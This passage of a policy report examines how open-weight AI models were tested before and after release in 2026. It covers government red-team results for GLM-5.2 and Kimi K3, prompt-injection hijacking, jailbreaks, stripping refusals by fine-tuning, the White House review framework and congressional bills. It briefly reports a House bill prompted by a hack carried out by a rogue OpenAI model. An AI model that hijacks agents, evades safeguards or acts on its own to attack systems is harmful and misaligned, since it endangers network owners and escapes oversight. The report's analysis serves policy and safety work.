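To combine the results, CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, the 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek's.

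A lab looking for customers has reason to choose tests that make its model look strong. The choice of tests would matter just as much if the lab had to show that its release posed little marginal risk, but it would then have reason to choose tests on which other open models scored just as well.

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, after the period Paskov and colleagues reviewed, and its published evidence had a similar gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that Z.AI had reported coding results but none for cyberattacks, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take control of an AI agent.

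In CAISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. It refused none of 10 exploit-development tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models in the comparison, though fewer than other Chinese models.

CAISI tried to get past these safeguards only by prompting, so it described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It did not test a copy without trained refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also acknowledges that AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities. Neither institute published the kind of fine-tuning test that OpenAI had run on gpt-oss. This may matter little for writing exploits, because GLM-5.2 already complied with such requests.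 But it refused some biology questions, so an altered copy could be noticeably more dangerous in that field than the one CAISI tested.

AISI's estimate of how far open models trail in cybersecurity depends on the task. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on narrow tasks, and one almost seven months older on a simulated attack on a company network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than narrow tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In the earlier calculation, extending the exposure from four months to seven lowers the acceptable chance of a missed danger from 2.5% to about 1.4%.

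Open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long run of the network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run on the hosted Opus models, although it was the weakest of these models.

### Kimi K3, tested four days before its weights were due

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, which left Moonshot four days to act on the results before its deadline.

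Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits for the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in about 20 of 41 tasks. The network simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best US models averaged 28.5. TechInformed points out that later steps take more work and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 takes less than half the effort of the full attack.

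Kimi K3 finished the whole simulation in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. If it were 10%, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes applied the result only to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the simulation.

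These results would have been awkward for Moonshot if it had asked the same questions as OpenAI. Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest hosted models but clearly ahead of the previous best open one. The institutes did not say whether Moonshot should release the weights, and there was no agreed threshold for deciding. Moonshot published them later that month.

The institutes assessed Kimi K3 while its weights were still private, and its hosting arrangements restricted what they could run, so they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark. Moonshot left seven business days between the hosted launch and the planned open release, about a third of the time the EU's code suggests for most outside evaluations. AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public, when the results could no longer inform the decision to release them.

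AISI's answer to this problem is the full-access audit, in which outside testers can alter the model before release the way an attacker would afterward. AISI's safeguards researchers consider these audits and careful selection of training data two of the most important techniques for open models.

### What a bad result can still change

Before release, a developer that gets a bad result can delay, retrain the model without the dangerous material, or offer it only as a hosted service. After release, it can take down the download page, which AISI thinks would still slow the model's spread. It can also publish a safer model good enough that people stop using the old one, though this would work better on ordinary users than on attackers, who have no reason to switch.

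Test results that arrive after release are more useful to people other than the developer. Companies that offer someone else's open model as a service can add filters. A business can use CAISI's hijacking tests to help decide whether to let GLM-5.2 read its email. AISI presents the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest hosted models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Defenders can use tests of open models to judge how much of that time has passed.

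Governments could also use a bad test result to set conditions for the next release. The institutes have not done this in their published tests, and the models they tested remain available.

### Tiers of openness and the developers' own frameworks

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose settling these questions before release. They wrote the paper in July 2025, shortly before gpt-oss came out, and posted it again in February 2026.

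Under Özcan and colleagues' tiers of openness, most models could still be free to download. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it through a verified-access programme or experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment that does not give them the weights. A developer that could not release a model safely in any form would not release it. Özcan and colleagues accept that this might leave most of the world without access to some of the most capable models.

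Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Developers could present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to the results that support them. Özcan and colleagues think international standards would be better in the long run, but that the formal process for setting them is too slow for AI.

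The proposal does not specify where to set the thresholds, and one of its own examples shows why this is the hardest part. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a general capability index. Özcan and colleagues present this as a sign of inconsistent standards, but acknowledge that the index does not measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests. R1 might have been better at mathematics and worse at virology, so a tier system would need tests of specific dangers rather than a general ranking.

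The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less prescriptive, mentioning stricter testing and exemptions as options for open models without choosing between them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* explains that the report series summarises scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. The 2026 edition does call for society to become more resilient to AI-related harm, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure, according to a summary by the research institute IISD. Such measures would help whether the harm came from a hosted model or a downloaded one.

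The Australian department says that 12 companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are rules they set for themselves, in 2025, but that outsiders find it difficult to verify whether companies follow them. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, which had a framework when it published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 but released no assessment of the model against it. The framework did not commit Meta to disclosing one. They found that Mistral, which also publishes open weights, had guidance on filtering users' inputs but no comparable framework for testing dangerous capabilities.

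OpenAI disclosed much more about gpt-oss but did not publish the decisive threshold. Z.AI's framework is more specific about open release, and the company's practice seems to have changed during 2026. Z.AI reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 in June, but finished its safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

These voluntary choices matter more as open models improve. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI coding research, lists large open models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.AI. On one test of command-line work, DeepSeek reported 90.6% for its open V4.1-Flash, slightly above the 89.1% for Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 5. Many cyberattacks also involve command-line work, but a high score does not show how well a model can attack a defended network, or what it would do after someone fine-tuned it for that purpose.

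## June to December 2026: the White House review and its exemption for open models

CAISI and AISI published most of their tests of open models after the weights were public. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review that would let the US government examine the most capable models before release. The order does not distinguish between open and hosted models, but the framework officials built from it reportedly excludes open models. The White House has not published the framework, so most public information about its treatment of open weights comes from unnamed people who heard officials describe it.

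### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Much of the order concerns defending computer networks. Section 3 covers the review and gives officials 60 days to prepare it.

They had to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and makes that decision. They share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

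Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as the period before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public could wait longer than a month.

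In an earlier draft, the request was for 90 days. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), that draft fell through two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation.

The order asks developers for access and leaves the testing to the government. A developer does not have to run its own tests, write a risk assessment or publish anything. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it. The order also has no provision for what should happen after a bad result. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report their red-team results, but it did not make release depend on those results either.

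Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. "Publication" naturally describes putting weights online, so the clause covers open-weight developers at least as clearly as it covers hosts.

The order does not mention open weights. An open model above the threshold would be a covered frontier model on the same terms as a hosted one. An open-weight developer could follow the order's steps by giving access first to the government, then to trusted partners, and publishing the weights last. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in roughly this way.

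### What officials confirmed and what others reported

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that talks with industry about next steps were under way, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The official said that the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

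The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among them. Forlini found it unclear whether the text was final. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the participants discussed open-source models and the White House declined to comment.

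The most detailed account of the framework's contents is Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on several people briefed on the meetings. They said the framework covers only closed-source, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk. It excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The sources also said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

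Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported it more cautiously, writing that open models "appear to have been left out". Few people attended the briefings, so these accounts may share sources. They are good evidence that officials described open models as exempt on 4 August, but weaker evidence of the framework's exact wording.

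| Subject | Text of the order, 2 June | Unnamed sources on the framework, 4–5 August | White House official to Axios, 3 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed-source, state-of-the-art models with national security risks | No details |
| Open models | No distinction | Excluded, though officials were considering an extension | No details |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | 30 days before release, in a high-security environment with logs of who uses the model | No details |
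| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publication | Benchmark classified; no rule on publishing the framework | No plan to publish | Complete, unclassified, and not for general release |

### The exclusion and the disclaimer

Of the two reported provisions on open models, only the definition of covered models as closed-source exempts open models from review before release. The disclaimer applies only after release, so officials could have combined it with a test of every powerful open model before publication. It gives up little control over the weights, because no government can recall copies that people have downloaded. It may matter more to companies that host or build on someone else's open model, since it assures them that this framework will not stop them.

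"Closed-source" is also hard to apply as a label before release. Every model is closed while its developer is training it, so officials would have to rely on the developer's plans.

Suppose a US lab finishes a model in October that is better at hacking than any other. If the lab plans to offer it only through an API, the model meets the reported definition and the lab can submit it for review. If the lab plans to publish the weights at once, the model apparently falls outside the framework. If the lab plans a hosted launch in November and an open release in January, the review would presumably take place before November. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so reviewers might test the model with its filters in place. None of the published accounts mentions a second review in January, when those filters would no longer provide protection.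 The state laws in California, New York and Illinois have a similar gap, while the EU's code of practice calls for a new assessment.

### The reported extension to open models

Officials presented the exemption as provisional on the day they described it. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cites people familiar with the 4 August meeting who said that officials were considering extending the review to open-weight models. Xinhua, summarising US press reports, said that open models might face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability.

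WIRED reported on 12 August that the White House would include open models in its review once they reached frontier-level capabilities. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) describes this as a reversal, or at least a softening, of what officials had told companies earlier that month.

How much this would change depends on whether "frontier-level" means a fixed level of ability or the level of the best models at the time. Suppose the NSA sets its threshold at 100 points on a cyber test. A hosted model scores 100 in April, when no other model does better, and goes through the review. An open model scores 100 in October, when the best hosted model scores 130. The open model qualifies for review if the threshold is fixed but not if it rises with the best models, even though it has the ability that made officials want to examine the hosted model in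 April.

The order fits a fixed threshold better, because it tells officials to set one on a benchmark, although they could raise it later. The reported phrase "state-of-the-art" suggests a moving threshold. AISI found in July that the open models it tested were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. If that gap persisted and officials used a moving threshold, the extension might cover almost no open models.

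### Calls for publication and the position in December

Critics of the secrecy mostly accepted that the benchmark itself might need to stay classified, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the framework's changing contents.

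In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called on the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nvidia, a major US developer of open-weight models, did attend, but a smaller lab would have had to learn from news reports whether the review applied to its next model.

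On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), together with an industry accord signed by six companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures concern how a company governs itself, and an audit of its controls would not necessarily show whether a particular set of weights was safe to publish.

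On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed what the public still did not know about the August framework, including which models it covered, who had access to the text, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters for AISI, a British government body that has tested US models before release. The same month, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen Executive Order 14409, on the grounds that the public should not have to take AI safety on faith when developers could supply verifiable evidence.

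The administration was still working out its relationship with developers in late October. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links this work to a task force under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

As of early December, the White House does not appear to have published the framework or announced that it covers open models. The best-supported account is therefore still the one from August, in which open models are exempt but officials intend to include the most capable ones at some point. Officials could have changed the framework since then and told only certain companies.

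### How voluntary the review is

Developers can legally decline the review. Just Security argues that Trump could not have made it compulsory through this order, because the order invokes no statute that would allow a permit system. Courts would quickly block any attempt to run a permit system without a statute behind it.

But section 3(c) limits only the powers officials can derive from section 3, and the government has other powers over AI companies. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. On 26 June, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" when he announced it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing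 System*, also by Conner, says Axios reported the administration's approval for a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI launched the model the next day. Later that month, Forlini reports, Google said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Conner calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute did so in August. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, described the approvals as an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. These critics disagree about much else in AI policy, which makes their agreement here more persuasive.

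Their evidence shows that the government pressured developers, but some of their claims go too far. Conner says the action against Anthropic contradicted the order's promise not to create a licensing requirement. The action did go against the spirit of that promise, but its legal basis was the Commerce Department's export regulations, which section 3(c) does not affect.

Neither company had refused a review, and government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch. Both cases came before the August framework. There is no public record of what happens to a company that declines to take part in the framework, but after what happened in June, a US developer with a large hosted business would have good reason to take part.

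The same pressure would affect an open-weight developer less once it had published its weights. Chinese developers have even less reason to cooperate. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese labs do not need (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

Extending a voluntary review to open models might therefore bring in Nvidia or Meta, but probably not Moonshot AI or Alibaba. Axios lists other measures US officials have considered for Chinese models. One would have let US companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was using the Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organisations. Such measures could limit who uses a Chinese model in the United States, but they would not produce evidence about it before its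 weights became public.

The exemption spares US open-weight developers a delay of up to 30 days, but it may also reduce their sales. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they can submit a model or what that would mean in practice. Some fear that customers will see closed models as "government-approved" and prefer them. A bank choosing between two models, for example, might take a completed review as a sign of quality, even though the review is secret and tests mainly for hacking ability.

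### Which releases the government examined first

Forlini's examples of early government involvement all concern models whose developers did not release the weights: Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. If officials had found a serious danger in one of them after launch, its developer could have added a filter or withdrawn the service.

Open models received less scrutiny before release that summer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after Z.AI published the weights. It could test only Moonshot's hosted version of Kimi K3 before the model's open release.

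The calculation at the start of this report suggests how much harm this order of priorities might allow. Suppose the chance of a missed danger is 5%, the monthly harm is 100, and a review would halve that chance. For a hosted model withdrawn after one month, expected harm falls from 5 to 2.5. For an open model that people use for two years, it falls from 120 to 60, so the same review prevents 24 times as much harm. If similar open models would have appeared after four months anyway, the review prevents 10 units of harm, still four times as much as for the hosted model.

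These figures assume that both models are equally dangerous. Officials could reasonably begin with hosted models if those were far more capable, and in mid-2026 the strongest hosted models were well ahead of Kimi K3 in hacking. Reviewing them can also give early warning of what open models will soon be able to do, as NTIA argued in 2024. Officials would need to share the findings beyond a small group of trusted partners for that warning to help the many companies and hospitals that would have to defend themselves.

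Finding out whether a particular open model was safe to publish would take tests of the model itself, not just early warning. Many of these tests might fit within 30 days, which include about 21 business days, slightly more than the 20 that the EU's code suggests for most outside evaluations.

If the White House extends the framework, it would also need to change its reported advice to submit a nearly finished product. Testing such a product makes sense for a hosted launch, but for an open release, reviewers would need permission to fine-tune the model and remove its refusals, as an attacker could do on the day the weights came out.

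## June to December 2026: bills before Congress

The White House can only invite developers to take part in its review, but Congress could make them produce evidence before a release. Members proposed several ways of doing this between June and December 2026. None had become law by 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the same risk report before an open-weight release as before a hosted launch. A company that hosts a model first and publishes the weights later would usually need a second report. It could publish either report on the same day as the model.

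| Proposal | Stage | Main requirement or power | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Discussion draft | Risk report by deployment; audits of large developers | The developer, then licensed auditors |
| AI "kill switch" bill, July | House bill | Shutdown or restriction of risky models | The government |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | House bill, later revised | Risk report by deployment; emergency orders | The developer and licensed assessors; the Commerce Secretary for orders |
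| Senate negotiators' draft, September | No text published by mid-September | Duty of care; power to block a release | The government, subject to court challenge |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Bill | Ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced development | Congress, then a new department |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Approval before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
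| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Safety frameworks, evaluations and emergency powers | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Its evidence rule resembles those in California, New York and Illinois state law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, covering intended uses, risk assessments and steps to reduce the risks. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also need a public safety framework and an auditor licensed by CAISI.

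The auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois requires only the first check. CAISI would license the auditors, but the summary gives it no role in approving individual releases.

The summary lists no exemption or extra test for open-weight models. The only difference is in security. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says the framework would cover the protection of "nonpublic" weights, so a developer's duty to protect its weights would end when it published them.

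The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this turned the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. The override would probably have stopped New York from using its new rule-making power to require a fresh risk summary when a developer publishes the weights of a hosted model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes that Congress had produced many AI bills but made little progress towards passing them.

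### Publishing weights under the FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with a bill on frontier models alone. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists five sponsors from both parties and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines deployment in nearly the same words as the three state laws, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

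Unlike the state laws, the bill also specifies what happens when a hosted model later becomes downloadable. A developer must report on every new model and every "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model, and "releasing a model weight".

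In the state-law example, a company hosts a model in March 2028 and publishes the same weights in June. The states would probably let it rely on the March report, but the FRONTIER Act would probably require a new one in June. An assessment that cleared the model because of its filters would no longer be much use. The company could still argue that it needed no new assessment, for instance because its March tests had already covered a copy fine-tuned to remove refusals. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for such cases.

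| Duty or power | Hosted launch | Open release of a new model | Open release after hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | By launch | By release | A new one by release, if the change calls for a risk assessment |
| Government approval | None | None | None |
| Outside assessment of the largest developers | At least every six months | Same | Same, and officials can order an extra one |
| Protecting the weights | For as long as they are private | Until publication | Until publication |
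| Emergency order | Can stop the whole service | Can stop publication, but cannot retrieve copies | Same |

A company that published its weights without first hosting the model would have to submit one report, as a host would. The July text therefore adds a step for companies that switch from hosting to open release, but not for open release as such. It doesn't exempt open models, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model by fine-tuning it as an attacker would. The Under Secretary could perhaps add such a test when setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, although the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes this rule-making authority as narrow.

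The bill could cover open-weight labs that California and New York leave out. It defines "large" developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A lab that earned $200 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI in that time would qualify, but it would fall below the states' threshold of $500 million in revenue in a single year. Penalties of up to $1 million a day for a missing report would also apply to smaller frontier developers, whereas the two states penalise only large ones.

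Other drafters have named open release more explicitly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill to create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill would have banned deployment, expressly including open-source release, unless the developer complied with the programme. A private model statute by the policy writer Dean Ball defines "distribution mode", with separate entries for open weights, full open source, hosting and on-device use. Congress could use such a definition to set different tests for each mode, which is hard to do with a single word such as "deploy".

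### Licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent assessor licensed by the government. The assessor would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given their probability and size.

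This resembles the calculation at the start of this report. So a model with a 5% chance of a missed danger could again pass as a hosted service but fail if released with open weights, unless open release has far larger benefits or similar models already exist.

Failing the assessment would not stop the release. The assessor would recommend changes, the developer would have 14 days to respond, and the assessor would then have a week to say whether the response was adequate. The July text does not make the developer wait for these steps before publishing weights. The assessor would have to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, within 72 hours, only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

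The baseline for these judgments is also uncertain. Like the state laws, the bill excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. But for weapons, it counts only help that is "not publicly available", without specifying that the public source must be something other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore argue that help already available from an open model doesn't count. Each open release would then raise the baseline for the next, which is also the problem with NTIA's method.

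### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a term that includes impending risks. The Secretary could limit an order to particular channels of access, or to versions without specified safeguards. An order could therefore allow a company to host its model with filters while forbidding it to publish the weights.

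The Secretary would have to act before the company published the weights, and might not know about the plan in time. If the company published its report and its weights on the same day, an order issued the next day would come after the weights were already public.

An order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. That last group might include a website that distributed the weights under an agreement with the developer. Although the order would automatically apply to fine-tuned and otherwise modified versions of the model, it would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the weights a week earlier.

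The time limits also make it harder for the government to keep weights private. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order 90, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Keeping a model unpublished for two years would take a provisional order, a final order and seven renewals. The Secretary could try to replace an order on a hosted service that lapsed by mistake, but if an order against publication lapsed, the developer could release the weights that day.

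In a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, which puts the burden of proof on the government, as NTIA recommended in 2024. Section 8 would also become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose, as it arguably did with Anthropic.

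### Blocking a release and shutting down a model

The House bill for shutdown powers was a response to a hack by an OpenAI model. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, reports that it would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter, said, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). In October, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee considering the FRONTIER Act, backed the idea.

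The comparison with brakes suits a hosted model, because the government only has to give an order to one company. But once people have downloaded the weights, each copy has its own operator, and officials don't know who most of the operators are.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model causes 100 units of harm a month, and the government orders a shutdown a week after release. The expected harm is about 1.25 units if the model is hosted, but close to 120 if it is open and people keep using it for two years. An order blocking release would reduce both figures to zero, because nobody outside the company would have the model yet. It would also lose the benefits of a model that may have been safe.

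A shutdown order would require the developer of an open-weight model to close its download page and stop publishing updates. If the law also covered cloud companies, the order could remove a very large model from the machines most users need to run it, but it would have much less effect on a model that fits on a laptop.

Officials also need evidence at different times to use these powers. A report that comes out on launch day can support a decision to shut down a hosted service the following week. But officials can block an open release only if they get the report and have time to check it while the weights are still private. Even then, a block works only on companies that American authorities can reach, so a lab in Beijing could ignore it and upload its model.

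### Duty of care, approval and inspection

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters based its report on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

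No bill text had come out, so there was no definition of release or rule on open weights to examine. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

A duty to design for safety could be more demanding for open release, because a careful designer would have to expect people to remove the safeguards. SB 1047 had a similar effect. But the federal bill would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have them. As with the White House framework, a standard that rose with the best hosted models might never cover open ones. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by 9 October the bill appeared to be far from a deal.

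Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. The bill came after *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), which called in September for laws to place independent monitors inside AI companies.

This reverses the burden of proof in the July FRONTIER Act, because a lack of evidence could delay a release instead of allowing it. The rule could cover downloads as well as hosted services if "release" is defined as broadly as "deploy" is in the FRONTIER Act. The regulator would then have to decide whether approval for a hosted launch also covered later publication of the weights. If it did, a company could get a licence because of its filters and then publish the model without them.

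The SAFE AI Act began as an outline that three House members published on 19 November. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors want safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and an emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

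A fuller discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues report that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models act against third parties in unintended ways. On-site evaluators could test the weights before publication, which would deal with the problem of reports arriving too late. Liability would be easier to assign for a hosted model than for a downloaded one that someone else had altered. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, and several generations of open models could come out before then.

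By December, Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, whose July text would have overridden state laws on risk reports, audits and incidents. Hashim and colleagues say that none of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws, and that the revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. If the Act keeps the July definition of a substantial modification, it would still fill the gap those state laws leave when a company publishes the weights of a hosted model.

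Two other proposals entered the debate in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers principles from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill, which leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than under existing law. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

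### The ban on superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

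A ban on building a system applies before anyone chooses how to release it, so a developer could not avoid the ban by hosting the model instead of publishing the weights. No evidence would make a banned system acceptable. For other systems, the evidence requirement would depend on the federal rules that end the pause. The bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (Reason, November 2026). If a model already available for download had those traits, enforcing the ban would mean finding the people who had copies.

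### Proposals to protect open models

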